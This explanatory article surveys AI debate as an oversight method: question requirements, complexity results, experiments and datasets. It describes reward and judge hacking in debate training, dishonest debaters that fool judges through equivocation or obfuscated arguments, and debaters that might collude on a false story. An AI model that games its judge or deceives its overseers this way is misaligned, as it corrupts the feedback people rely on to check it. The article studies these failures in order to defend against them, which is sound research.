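# What makes a question suitable for AI debate: difficulty, probabilistic claims and data

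## What is AI debate, and why does the choice of question matter?

AI debate is a method for supervising artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Two systems argue over a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which one won. Developers can use the verdict to train the systems, by rewarding the winner, or to check an answer one of them has given. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that a judge who could not answer a question alone might still recognise the right answer after hearing two strong opponents attack each other's case.

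Developers need a method like debate because of how they train AI. A system produces an answer, something scores it, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For some tasks a program can do the scoring, by comparing a number with the known result or running tests on a piece of code. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that no program can score, in which an AI agent carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. Even an expert would struggle to grade the result, because the brief is loose, many decisions have several defensible options, and some requirements are unwritten, such as not computing statistics for hundreds of subgroups and then choosing the most surprising one to analyse.

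If a judge grades answers it can't reliably check, the system can learn to produce answers the judge rates highly, whether or not they are correct. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics and rewarded it based on a weaker model's verdicts. The reward kept rising, but the share of correct answers peaked early and then fell. Researchers call this reward hacking, or judge hacking when the system exploits a judge's weakness.

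One remedy is to have a second system point out the flaws that the judge misses. But the second system may be wrong about a flaw, in which case somebody has to rebut it, and the rebuttal may have a flaw too. Debate lets this exchange continue until the judge can decide.

### The game

The basic version has five steps:

1. Both debaters, conventionally called Alice and Bob, receive the question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
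3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as "choose the debater who said the most useful true thing".
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss.

Both debaters may defend the truth, but experimenters usually assign one of them a false answer to see whether a lie can win. After training, a user can take the answer from step 2 without holding the debate.

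The opposite rewards in step 5 keep the debaters from helping each other. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both seemed honest, but saw that the two could then agree on a consistent false story and both get the reward. With opposite rewards, each debater gains by exposing the other's lies. But the proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Whether that is true has to be determined separately for each setting, according to the 2018 paper, and the question under debate is a large part of the setting.

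### One path through the tree

In the paper's example, a traveller asks where to go on holiday and judges the answers. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The traveller leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice then objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, which puts Alaska ahead. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, Bali wins.

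The judge has changed their mind twice by now, so even if the judge feels sure, the debate should continue until the losing debater can't think of another statement that would change the judge's mind.

Alice and Bob left many points unmentioned, such as the beaches, the price of the flight, jet lag and the Alaskan summer. All the possible points, with every reply to each and every reply to those, form a branching tree far too large to show anyone. The debate followed a single path through that tree, but the path is evidence about the rest. If Bob had no good answer to an objection about price, a strong Alice would have looked ahead, raised the price and won. She raised the passport instead and lost, which suggests that the price objection would have lost too. Similarly, a novice at the board game Go cannot assess a professional's opening move but can count the score at the end, and one game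 between strong players is some evidence about how good the opening was.

The inference depends on the players' skill. If Alice never thought of the price, the transcript contains no information about it. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with human players at OpenAI, said in an interview with Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, that a win supports the winning answer only if the opponent raised the relevant criticisms.

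The rules also have to keep the debate to a single line of argument. If Alice responds to the case for Bali by switching her answer from Alaska to Hawaii, she should lose, because Bali was already a sufficient reply to Alaska. This rule would be silly for friends planning a trip, but in training it forces each debater to open with its best answer.

The holiday example is an easy case for debate because the judge knows best what they enjoy, understands every statement, and can look up how long it takes to get a passport. Judges would have fewer of these advantages on most of the questions people want to use debate for.

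### Recursive debate and the human oracle

For harder questions, the debaters need to narrow the dispute. In recursive debate, one debater supports a claim with smaller claims, the opponent picks one to dispute, and the process repeats on that subclaim until they reach one the judge can decide.

Counting prime numbers shows how debate works. Alice states how many primes there are among the first million or so whole numbers. The judge can check whether one number is prime but doesn't have time to check a million. So Alice must also say how many of the primes are in the lower half, which fixes the number in the upper half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob names that half. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about twenty halvings, only one number is left, and the judge checks it. If Alice's counts are all correct, Bob loses whichever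 halves he challenges.

Ordinary work is harder to divide neatly, but the same pattern applies. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) imagine one AI system that submits a large change to a software project and another that reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns a wrong value. The first system traces the function step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to an outside library, and the first system cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the running version differs from the documented one, so the judge only has to look up a version number.

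To prove results about such games, theorists replace the person with a human oracle, which takes a question small enough for a person to answer and returns yes or no. Li and colleagues write it as a function O: {0,1}ⁿ → {0,1}, where the input is a question encoded as n bits and the output is a single bit. The debaters and the judge can query the oracle but can't see how it produces its answers, and a good set of rules settles a large problem with few queries. The model leaves out much of human psychology, including fatigue and inconsistency, since the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question.

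The best-known theoretical result dates from 2018. Irving and colleagues replaced the judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. A judge of this kind working alone can answer the questions in the class P. If a single adviser supplies a proof for the judge to check, the reach extends to the class NP. In a debate, Alice needs an opening statement x₀ such that for every reply x₁ from Bob there is a further statement x₂, and so on, that ends with the judge on Alice's side:

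∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

Here q is the question, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". When the number of turns may also grow polynomially, debate reaches every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This class includes perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go. A judge of modest power can therefore reach correct verdicts on problems far too long for it to work through. As Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) put it in *Debate is efficient with your time*, the judge only has to adjudicate between competing solutions.

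The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge applies the algorithm H without error. Real judges have biases, and real debaters have limits. One debater may make a false argument whose flaw neither side can feasibly find (an obfuscated argument). The 2018 paper presents the result as an analogy. It gives a reason to think that a weak judge need not limit what debate can settle, but it doesn't show which actual questions people and machines can settle this way.

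### A coin and a contract

Suppose a coin is tossed, and two debaters can see how it landed but the judge can't. Irving and colleagues use this case to show where debate stops working, and Irving and Askell (2019) return to it in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* when they ask that a debate contain some facts the judge can check. Alice says heads and Bob says tails. If Alice adds that the coin lies near the edge of the table with the portrait facing up, Bob can describe the opposite just as fluently. Breaking the claim into subclaims doesn't help, because the judge can't check any of them. More intelligent debaters wouldn't help either. The judge can only guess, and training on those guesses would reward whichever style of assertion the judge finds believable.

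Suppose the question is whether the buyer may cancel a three-hundred-page supply contract on thirty days' notice. Alice says yes and cites a clause. Bob says that an annex overrides the clause for orders already placed. Alice says that the annex lapsed in March. The judge reads one line of the annex and knows who was lying, without having read the rest of the contract. The judge would probably not have found that line unaided. Because a false statement about the line loses the game, a debater who looks ahead has reason to avoid arguments that would lead to one.

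The coin question is easier for anyone who can see the coin, but only the contract question lets the judge check the disagreement against evidence that does not depend on either debater's word. Very little of this evidence can be enough. In another game from the 2018 paper, the debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, the judge does not, and each debater may reveal one pixel. If Alice lies about the colour of a pixel, Bob can reveal it and win, so if he leaves it covered, he has in effect conceded the point. In informal play, the honest side usually won. Too much access also makes a question unsuitable, because a judge who can see the whole photograph does not need a debate about it.

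### Information gaps, capability gaps and consultancy

Debate is meant for systems that know or reason better than the judge. In 2018 such systems were scarce, so Irving and colleagues gave the debaters an advantage in knowledge instead of reasoning by hiding information from the judge. In their experiment, the judge was a small neural network that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. With randomly chosen pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, accuracy rose to 88.9% if the dishonest debater had to name a false digit in advance, but only to 74.4% if it did not. This is a good reason to make debaters commit to their answers in step 2.

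Hiding material from the judge creates an information gap. Later experimenters did this with text by letting the debaters read an article and showing the judge only the passages they quoted. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, gave judges a tool that confirms whether a quotation occurs in the article, but they called hiding the article an artificial limit on the judge. A person overseeing a very capable AI may have every document open and still not follow the reasoning because of a capability gap, a difference in skill or knowledge that remains when both sides see the same material.

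The same question can be debated with a gap in either information or ability between debaters and judge. Kenton and colleagues used GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, in two versions, one where only the debaters had an article explaining the answer and one where nobody had it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, hid no material from the judges. They created the gap by having Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides before judges who were non-experts or less capable models. The distinction matters for interpreting results because, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate over a hidden passage may help merely because the debaters supply evidence from it. Such a gain is weak evidence that debate helps a judge assess reasoning the judge can already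 see.

A judge's accuracy after a debate also needs a baseline. One is the judge's accuracy when answering alone, and another is consultancy, in which a single adviser argues to the judge with no opponent. Julian Michael, in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, credits his team's study with introducing consultancy as a baseline. In the usual form, the experimenter assigns the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise, and the judge may ask questions before deciding. A judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%. Consultancy imitates the worst case of ordinary human feedback, in which a persuasive system faces an evaluator who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. It is easy to beat for that reason, as Kenton and colleagues concede, and some experimenters now let the consultant choose which answer to argue for.

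### Testing debate and using it

To measure whether debate leads judges to the truth, an experimenter must already know the truth from another source, but a developer who wants to train a system with debate usually has no such source. Irving and Askell pointed out this problem early, noting that debate is meant for cases without another source of truth because a developer who had one would train on it directly. They propose testing debate on questions where the experimenter knows the answer and the judge does not.

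In their training experiment, Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics because every problem came with a reference answer. They withheld those answers from the debate training and used them only to measure accuracy. The real tasks they have in mind, such as summarising very long documents, doing open-ended research and weighing one value against another, have no answer key. Nobody could see accuracy peak on these tasks and stop training at that point, so the method has to stay reliable without that check.

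A question that works in a test of debate may still be unsuitable for training. The 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues used 128 questions for each task and models that had not been trained to debate. In theory, though, verdicts can be relied on to be accurate only after training on the judge's verdicts is complete. If untrained debaters rarely fool the judge on a question, they may do so more often after thousands of rounds in which they are rewarded for it. Unlike training, checking a single answer doesn't require a large supply of questions, but it depends entirely on one opponent finding the objection that matters.

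## What have researchers required of a debate question?

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell set out requirements for questions used in debate experiments without AI. In 2019 no AI system could argue a serious question in ordinary language, so they proposed that people play both debaters and the judge. Researchers could then learn early whether honest play wins. Some of the requirements make sense only for human players, and several matter only in an experiment, where someone has to know whether the judge decided correctly.

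### The 2019 list

The list has nine items:

1. The experimenter knows the true answer. Otherwise there is nothing to compare the verdict with.
2. The false answer is plausible. If the truth is obvious, the honest debater wins however poor the judge is, and the win is uninformative.
3. The debaters know more than the judge. If they don't, asking them direct questions is enough.
4. A complete argument for the answer is too long for the debate. A debater who can write out a full proof has no need to respond to the opponent, so the task doesn't test the exchange.
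5. The judge can check some facts, by recognising them once a debater points them out or by looking them up. The hidden coin toss fails on this point.
6. Lying debaters don't give themselves away. People may betray a lie by their tone of voice, their eyes or the time they take to invent it. An AI may have no such "tells".
7. There are enough questions, judges and debaters for statistically significant results, even when researchers want to compare many versions of the rules.
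8. The question brings out a known bias in the judge. This one is optional.
9. The task resembles the questions in science, mathematics or ethics that people will want AI to answer. This is an ideal, not a condition.

Irving and Askell remark that requiring a known true answer and a plausible false one amounts to requiring that a question be "not too hard" and "not too easy". A question is too hard to experiment with if nobody can settle it, and too easy if the judge can settle it at a glance. These limits apply to different people, so a question can meet both if the experimenter has something the judge lacks, such as an answer key, a degree in the subject or a week to think.

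The requirement of a long argument rules out some otherwise attractive questions, such as which of two options pays more on average. Psychologists have studied choices between gambles for decades and documented the biases people show, and a computer can generate as many of these choices as anyone wants. But one line of arithmetic answers the question. If the options are $2 for certain and a gamble that pays $1 with a probability of 40% and $3 otherwise, the gamble pays 0.4 × $1 + 0.6 × $3 = $2.20 on average. The honest debater only has to write that line, and the liar can say almost nothing against it.

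Biases are on the list because debate might correct them or make them worse. A judge with a racial bias might set it aside once a debater points it out, or might reward the debater who plays to it. One of the examples is a study in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés, randomly assigned names that sounded white or African American, and found that the name changed the chance of a reply. Irving and Askell suggest adding a few steps of debate to the decision about whether to call an applicant back. Nobody knows which applicants deserve a call, but most people agree that the name should make no difference, so an experimenter could measure the bias without knowing the right answer for any applicant.

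They also ask whether debates about statistical questions "make it too easy to lie with statistics". They had no data on this, but the worry is reasonable. A debater can mislead the judge with numbers that are all verifiably correct, for example by picking a time period or a subgroup in which a treatment looks effective.

### The single-pixel game against the list

Irving and Askell went through the list using their own photograph game, in which each debater can reveal one pixel to the judge. In the version for human players, the debaters can also draw rectangles on the picture, and the judge sees the rectangles but not the picture. In one example, the photograph shows a puppy. The honest player draws a box around a long, floppy ear. The liar marks a part of the same ear that looks pointed and calls it a cat's ear. The honest player replies that part of the head would then be in a spot where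 there is only brick. The liar says the ear is sticking out from behind the bricks. The honest player answers that there would then be an edge, and draws a box where it should be, in which everything is the same colour. The liar resigns because one pixel could now settle the dispute.

The game meets six of the nine requirements. The debaters can see at once whether the animal is a cat or a dog, so the true answer is known. Either answer is plausible to a judge who has seen one or two pixels. The debaters know more than the judge because only they see the whole picture. A complete argument would have to list an enormous number of pixels and explain how they fit together. The judge can check a pixel, and photographs are plentiful.

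The picture game is unrealistic and has no obvious connection with any bias. Its most damaging failure is that the liar can be caught through tells, signs of lying that have little to do with the arguments, because this could produce a false success. For example, a judge can give each player fifteen seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible. The honest player reads them off, while the liar has to invent consistent details quickly and stumbles. The honest side then wins for a reason that might disappear with an AI that lies fluently, and an experimenter who looked only at the win rate would conclude that debate works.

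Debates between experts come closer to the intended use. Irving and Askell describe two informal ones about theoretical computer science, with laypeople as judges. The first was about whether two classes of problems, P and BPP, are probably the same (roughly, whether random choices let a computer solve more problems efficiently). The layperson who sat through the debate misunderstood the question at the start, which the honest debater never noticed, and picked the liar. In the second debate, about how fast a quantum computer could solve a standard logic problem, the judge could ask questions throughout, and every judge who read the transcript identified the honest side. That question had no proven answer, so the "true" answer was the one both debaters believed. This standard is good enough for an experiment, but it limits the questions to ones on which experts agree.

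### The 2020 list

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI held debates of this kind in the second half of 2019. Their 2020 account, *Writeup*, explains that they first tried several kinds of task, including questions about a text that only the debaters could read in full. They settled on *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that require little calculation but a good grasp of the concepts. They wanted concepts that would confuse the judge, so that the debaters' advantage would be in capability rather than information.

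One team of researchers looked for six properties in a debate question. Smart, attentive judges should often get the question wrong while debaters reliably get it right, since otherwise nobody could tell whether debate was helping. The experimenters should understand the problem well enough to follow which claims in a debate are false and how the parts of an argument support each other. There should be no simple, decisive argument, because the team wanted problems that require several lines of reasoning. The question should need little formal mathematics, because the team was already fairly confident that debate works there. The debaters should know the answer because they understand the problem, not only because they have seen what happens. Finally, anyone who understands the problem should see that one answer is clearly right.

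Much of this overlaps with the 2019 list, but two requirements are new: the debaters must understand the answer, and there must be only one. Both came from questions that had gone wrong. The new list leaves out tells, biases and the need for a large supply of questions. The team was small, debated mostly among themselves and changed the rules after each failure, so they had less need of statistics. They wanted "the easiest thing that should work but doesn't", because a failure on an easy question is easier to diagnose.

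#### The ice cube

In one question that Barnes and colleagues used, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water. The judge has to decide whether the water level will rise, fall or stay the same when the ice melts.

The water level doesn't change when the ice melts. A floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, a principle that also solves the puzzle without a bubble in the University of Illinois' *Floating Ice* (2007). Suppose the cube contains 92 grams of ice and a bubble of 20 cubic centimetres, whose air weighs almost nothing. While it floats, it pushes aside 92 grams of water, or 92 cubic centimetres. When it melts, it becomes 92 grams of water, which fills exactly that space whatever the size of the bubble.

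The bubble still gives a dishonest debater plenty to say. Barnes and colleagues quote an argument from a debate about an iceberg with a bubble in a tub of water: when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. This argument counts only the displacement of the ice, but the water could spill over only if the total displacement of ice and air changed. Suppose the whole bubble lies below the waterline, so that the 92 cubic centimetres under water are 72 of ice and 20 of air. If the air leaks out and water takes its place, the ice settles until 92 cubic centimetres of ice are under water. The displacement of the ice has risen from 72 to 92, but the total is still 92.

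The argument works only if "the iceberg" means the ice alone in one step and the ice with its air in the next. If the honest debater attacks one step, the dishonest debater adopts the meaning that makes that step true. The debaters had 250 characters for each argument, and the honest debater could not reliably explain the switch to the judge. To fix this, the team added cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The dishonest debater then has to commit to one meaning before knowing which step the honest debater will attack.

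The ice cube question may have a knock-down argument, since the four-line calculation above would settle it for a physicist. But a layperson has to accept the principle first and then resist a rival argument that uses the same words. Whether a question has a short, decisive argument therefore depends partly on who is judging.

#### The slinky

The team tried a question about the behaviour of a slinky, a toy made of a long, loose spring. Videos showed the true answer beyond doubt, and a false answer was plausible because the behaviour was counterintuitive. But neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a convincing explanation of why the slinky behaves that way.

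The honest debater can therefore only say "I have seen it", a claim with no subclaims for the opponent to dispute. If the judge can watch the video, there is nothing left to debate. Otherwise, the problem is the same as with the hidden coin toss, except that the judge is worse off because only the liar can offer a mechanism. Barnes and colleagues concluded that they neither expected nor required debate to work on such questions, and avoided them.

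Leaving such questions out of an experiment is reasonable, but they will come up when debate is used in practice. In her 2021 interview with Filan, Barnes described knowledge that amounts to a rule of thumb that worked on all the examples a model has seen. To check each such claim, the judge would have to go through the training data. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that has to say which word is most likely to come next in a document. The system may be right without being able to explain the patterns it relied on. If another word is easier to defend, training by debate could push the system to choose that word over the accurate answer.

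#### Underspecified questions

Several other questions looked promising until someone tried to build the dishonest case. The team then noticed that the question was underspecified and that there was a reasonable argument for a different answer. On such a question, the debater defending the "false" answer may not be saying anything false, so a win for that side isn't evidence that lying helps a debater win.

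Barnes and colleagues hoped that changing the set-up would often be enough to leave one correct answer. Small details can change the answer, and the answer to the ice cube question depends on "water" meaning fresh water. Seawater is denser, so the same cube would push aside only about 90 cubic centimetres of it and then melt into 92, raising the level slightly. Experimenters thinking only about the right answer may miss an ambiguity like this, which is a good reason to write the strongest false case before accepting a question.

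### What dataset builders have added

The OpenAI team could discuss each question at length. Researchers who need a hundred or more have to write their requirements down as rules for screening. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, wanted claims about COVID-19 on which judges would already have strong opinions. They began with claims that experts had checked against journal articles and had the language model GPT-4o test each one against six rules:

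- a non-expert would find both "true" and "false" believable;
- people's existing beliefs might affect their first judgment;
- the claim contains specific facts that someone can verify in reliable sources;
- nothing in its style or structure gives the answer away;
- fact-checkers face claims like it in real life;
- its truth does not depend on a date or on missing context.

Further selection by hand left 121 claims, including one that pregnant women with the virus run a higher risk of severe illness. The judges were right about 62% of the time before they heard any argument, so the claims were neither obvious nor impossible to judge.

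Rahman and colleagues describe their six rules as part of an established set of nine. Five of the six correspond to items on the 2019 list, but the rule against dated or vague claims does not. It is closer to the OpenAI team's requirement of one right answer, since a claim about rising case numbers may be true in March and false in June. The rule about tells now concerns the wording of the claim, because AI debaters have no faces or voices.

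The rule about reliable sources resembles the 2019 requirement of checkable facts, but Irving and Askell wanted facts that the judge could check, while this rule gave the experimenters a trustworthy answer key. The judges in this experiment had no access to the scientific articles behind the claims and had to rely on the debaters, who could cite from a pool that deliberately included misinformation. A claim could therefore pass the screening even though the judge might have little to check it against except general knowledge and the consistency of the arguments.

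Carro and colleagues also required an answer that is objectively verifiable. They excluded matters of opinion because a debate can change a judge's mind on these without showing that the judgment has improved. The topic also had to be one that laypeople could form some belief about, and it had to represent the situations in which people will have to supervise AI. Most people have views on COVID-19, so they chose ten developments that few people know much about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). For each development, they wrote ten pairs of statements, one true and one false, similar in length and detail. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so constrained an existing market. The false one is that the government paid for exploratory research and then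 gave up on the idea. Before the debates, people picked the true statement 48% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

The dataset does less well by the OpenAI team's standards. Its questions are hard because the judge hasn't heard of the subject, and one citation from a source the judge trusts would settle many of them. No specialist checked the statements, and some are open to dispute. For one topic, the dataset treats as true the general belief that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs, but a specialist might well ask what counts as an organ.

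Knowing the right answer may not be enough for the experimenter either, because a judge can reject a false answer for a bad reason. Recchia and colleagues therefore want to know where a false argument goes wrong. They assembled five datasets, in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the invented language Lojban, in which experts have confirmed long solutions or marked the errors in them. If judges become less accurate as questions get harder, they may only be finding the debates harder to follow, or the debaters on both sides may have turned to specious arguments because these now win. Accuracy figures can't distinguish the two cases, but with the errors marked, an experimenter can see whether the honest debater found the real flaw. Recchia and colleagues also doubt that successes on questions made hard by hiding information, as in the pixel game, will carry over to questions that are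 hard in themselves.

Researchers drew a further requirement from a failed pilot, that a flaw in the argument should count against the answer. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal needed tasks whose answers a program could verify, and they used code and logic puzzles. Mathematics problems with a numerical answer looked equally suitable, but in trial debates models often reached the right number through illogical steps. This happened even on olympiad problems only a few months old, which the models were unlikely to have memorised. If a critic exposes a bad step in such a solution, the judge may reject a correct answer. Elasky and colleagues call mathematics graded by its final answer "a near miss" and suggest grading against a rubric instead, so that each item is a separate claim the judge can check.

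Kenton and colleagues, whose debaters trained on mathematics graded in this way, acknowledge that tasks with value judgments or ambiguous correctness may behave differently.

### Measuring debate and using it

Some of these requirements no longer apply once a developer stops testing debate and starts relying on it. For instance, an easy question then does no harm. Others still apply because the verdict would be unreliable without them.

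| Requirement | To measure debate | To use debate |
|---|---|---|
| Known true answer | Yes | No: people turn to debate because they lack one |
| Known location of the flaw | Yes, to see why a side won | No: finding it is the debaters' job |
| No tells | Yes | No: a tell would help the judge |
| Plausible false answer | Yes | No: an easy question only wastes a debate |
| No short, complete argument | Yes, to test the exchange | No: a short proof is welcome |
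| Known bias | Optional | No |
| Realistic task | Ideally | Real tasks are realistic already |
| Many questions and judges | Yes | For training, but not for checking one answer |
| Debaters who know more than the judge | Yes | Yes |
| Facts the judge can check | Yes | Yes |
| Debaters who can explain the answer | Yes | Yes |
| One right answer | Yes | Yes |
| A flaw in the argument counts against the answer | Yes | Yes |

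A developer could not rely for long on signs that a debater is lying. A debater that hid its lies better would win more often, so training would probably remove those signs.

The demand for one right answer is hardest to meet on questions of value, where even people who fully understand the question may disagree. Irving and Askell think it acceptable to give up on some questions. If people are poor judges of some kind of question, developers can prevent AI systems from pretending to answer it. When a decision depends on a disagreement between people, the system can choose an action that is reasonable on either view or leave the matter for people to deliberate further.

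Developers still need some known answers. Elasky and colleagues recommend that, before relying on debate for a new kind of task, developers use a small sample with known answers to measure whether the critic can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can alone. They also recommend reading some of the debates to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims or merely repeats them. Known answers are hardest to obtain for research proposals, long plans and the other work that people most want debate to supervise.

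## When is a question too hard for the judge?

A debate can be about a question that the judge cannot answer alone, as long as the judge can answer the smaller question at which the debate ends. In the prime-counting game, the debate is about how many of a million numbers are prime, but the judge only has to check whether one number is prime. The final question can still be too hard if the debate stopped too early, if the question is ambiguous, or if people tend to get that sort of question wrong.

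### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate how small the final question can be. They define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no question as the fewest bits a judge must read, from the debate and the question's data together, to be sure of the right verdict when the honest debater plays perfectly.

Suppose a circuit with a million gates computes the answer. Each gate takes two bits and outputs one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. Alice says the circuit's final output is 0, and Bob says it is 1.

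1. Alice writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob either accepts her values or names one gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. Twenty bits are enough to name any gate, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.
3. The judge reads Bob's 20 bits, then three of Alice's: the value of that gate and the values of its two inputs.
4. If the gate is wrong, Bob wins. He also wins if he names the final gate and Alice has written 1 there, because she has contradicted herself. Otherwise Alice wins.

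The judge has read 23 bits. For a circuit of s gates, the general result is

DQC(f) ≤ log₂(s) + 3

where f is the function that the circuit computes. If Alice's answer is false, at least one of her gates must be wrong, and Bob names it. If all her gates are right, he has nothing to name. Doubling the size of the circuit adds only one bit to the judge's work, and most of the bits are just an address. The judgment itself is about something like whether 1 AND 0 makes 1.

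If the answer depends on all n bits of data, the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits, because a judge who reads fewer can't consult enough different places in the data. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that a number of bits proportional to log(n) is enough for every problem that debates of reasonable length can decide. They put the number at around 20 for a million bits of data, however complex the problem, but this leaves out the constant of proportionality. If the circuit needed to check a debate had a trillion gates, their formula would still give only 43 bits.

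The proof assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Alice can write out a million values and Bob always finds the wrong one. It also assumes the judge knows the circuit and never makes a mistake. The problems Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open include debaters with limited computing power and judges who supply human values instead of computing an answer.

The assumption about mistakes matters a great deal. Suppose a judge evaluates every gate correctly, except that they think 1 AND 0 is 1. A dishonest Alice can try to put her only error at a gate of that kind. Bob names that gate because it is the only one with an error, but the judge sees nothing wrong with it. The verdict then depends on the one gate Alice chose, even if the judge is right about nearly all the others.

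### Debates that end too soon

The 23-bit debate also requires Alice to write a million values before the judge reads anything. Real debates have limits on length, and Kovařík and Carey (2019) studied the effect of such limits in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* In their model, the world is a long list of facts, and the answer depends on some of them. Each debater reveals one fact in each of N rounds. They assume the judge would catch a lie, so the debaters never lie. The judge updates probabilities correctly after each fact but doesn't consider why a debater chose to reveal it.

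If the answer depends on no more than N facts, either debater can reveal all of them alone, so the truth wins. But Kovařík and Carey show that with N + 1 facts, the error can be as large as possible. They describe three kinds of question where this happens.

*Unfair questions* need a longer argument on one side than on the other. Suppose the question is whether a factory passed all ten of its safety checks, which it did, and the judge initially thinks it is equally likely to have passed or failed each one. In a five-round debate, the honest debater reveals five passes, which leaves the judge with a probability of 1/2⁵, or about 3%, that the factory passed the other five. The opponent only has to talk about something else to keep the probability that low. Even after nine passes, the judge would put the probability that the factory passed all ten at only 50%.

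In *unstable debates*, each new fact can reverse the verdict. Suppose a debate is about whether an odd or even number of eleven switches are on. All of them are on, but the judge thinks each has a 1% chance of being on. The judge begins about 90% sure that the number is even. When a debater reveals one switch that is on, the judge becomes about 91% sure that the number is odd, and after the next switch about 92% sure that it is even. The judge is confident throughout and sides with whoever spoke last. The traveller choosing between Alaska and Bali was in a similar position when the passport objection came up.

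*Distracting evidence* is a point that seems to refute the true answer but has a good reply. The honest debater needs at least one round to answer each such point, and more if the reply has several parts. The debate may then end before the honest debater returns to the main argument.

These results look hard to reconcile with the 23 bits. Whether a number is odd or even is among the worst questions in Kovařík and Carey's model, but in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' model a judge could settle it for a million switches by reading about 25 bits. The models differ in what debaters may say. Kovařík and Carey let them reveal only individual facts, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues let Alice make claims about intermediate results and hold her to them. She can write down a running total, and Bob can name the step where it goes wrong. The factory question becomes easy in the same way, because the honest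 debater claims that all ten checks were passed and the opponent has to name one that wasn't. Kovařík and Carey themselves think that broad claims, and commitments that a debater can't later abandon, are critical to whether debate succeeds.

A question with many relevant facts becomes too hard for the judge when nobody can summarise those facts in a claim that the opponent can attack at one point. Stalling is harder to prevent. Kovařík and Carey consider a second debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly, but warn that this could be even harder to judge than the original question.

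Even a short debate over individual facts works well for some questions. If each fact is independent evidence for or against the answer, as with many pros and cons of buying a car, the facts' effects on the odds multiply, and their order doesn't matter. Suppose the odds start even, two facts in favour multiply them by 4 and by 2, and two facts against divide them by 3 and by 1.5. With all four facts, the odds are 8 to 4.5, a probability of 64%. In a one-round debate, each side would use its strongest fact and the judge would end at 4 to 3, or 57%, which is seven percentage points too low but still favours the same answer.

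Kovařík and Carey also note that if swapping the debaters' speaking order makes a large difference to who wins, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. An experimenter can run this test without knowing the right answer.

### Words with two meanings

A debate may end in a short question that is still too hard for the judge, who doesn't know what it means. This happened in the ice cube debates because the meaning of a phrase shifted, and Barnes and her colleagues used cross-examination to address the problem.

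Suppose a seller argues that a buyer owes a late fee because the goods were delivered on 28 March and the buyer had to pay within thirty days of delivery. The goods left the warehouse on 28 March but arrived on 9 April. The first statement is true if "delivered" means sent, and the second is true if it means received. The seller's debater can switch meanings to defend each statement, and the judge, who reads one statement at a time, sees nothing wrong.

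When the debaters are AIs, the developer can save a copy of each one at every point in the exchange. The honest debater can then ask the copy of its opponent that had just made the first statement whether "delivered" means sent or received. The copy answers without being told which statement the honest debater will attack. If it answers "sent", the second statement is false, and if it answers "received", the first one is. The honest debater shows the answer to the judge, who then only has to decide whether one statement is true in that sense. Being questioned this way does little harm to an honest debater, since all its copies can give the same answer.

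In the circuit debate, Alice's list of values also fixes what she is claiming, because she has to write every value before Bob names a gate. If she could choose the values afterwards, she could make any single gate look right. A saved copy fixes what a debater meant without making the debater write out the answer to every possible question in advance.

People can't be restored to an earlier state of mind, so experiments with human debaters can only approximate this kind of cross-examination. *Cognitive Science*, part of a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that more recent experiments have left it out, and asks researchers to try to reproduce its benefit. For now, the evidence that cross-examination helps comes mainly from a small team that was still changing its debate rules. It also helps only with words that have a few distinct meanings. If a debater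 calls a policy "fair", its copies may all give the same definition, but the judge may still be unable to apply it.

### Random and systematic error

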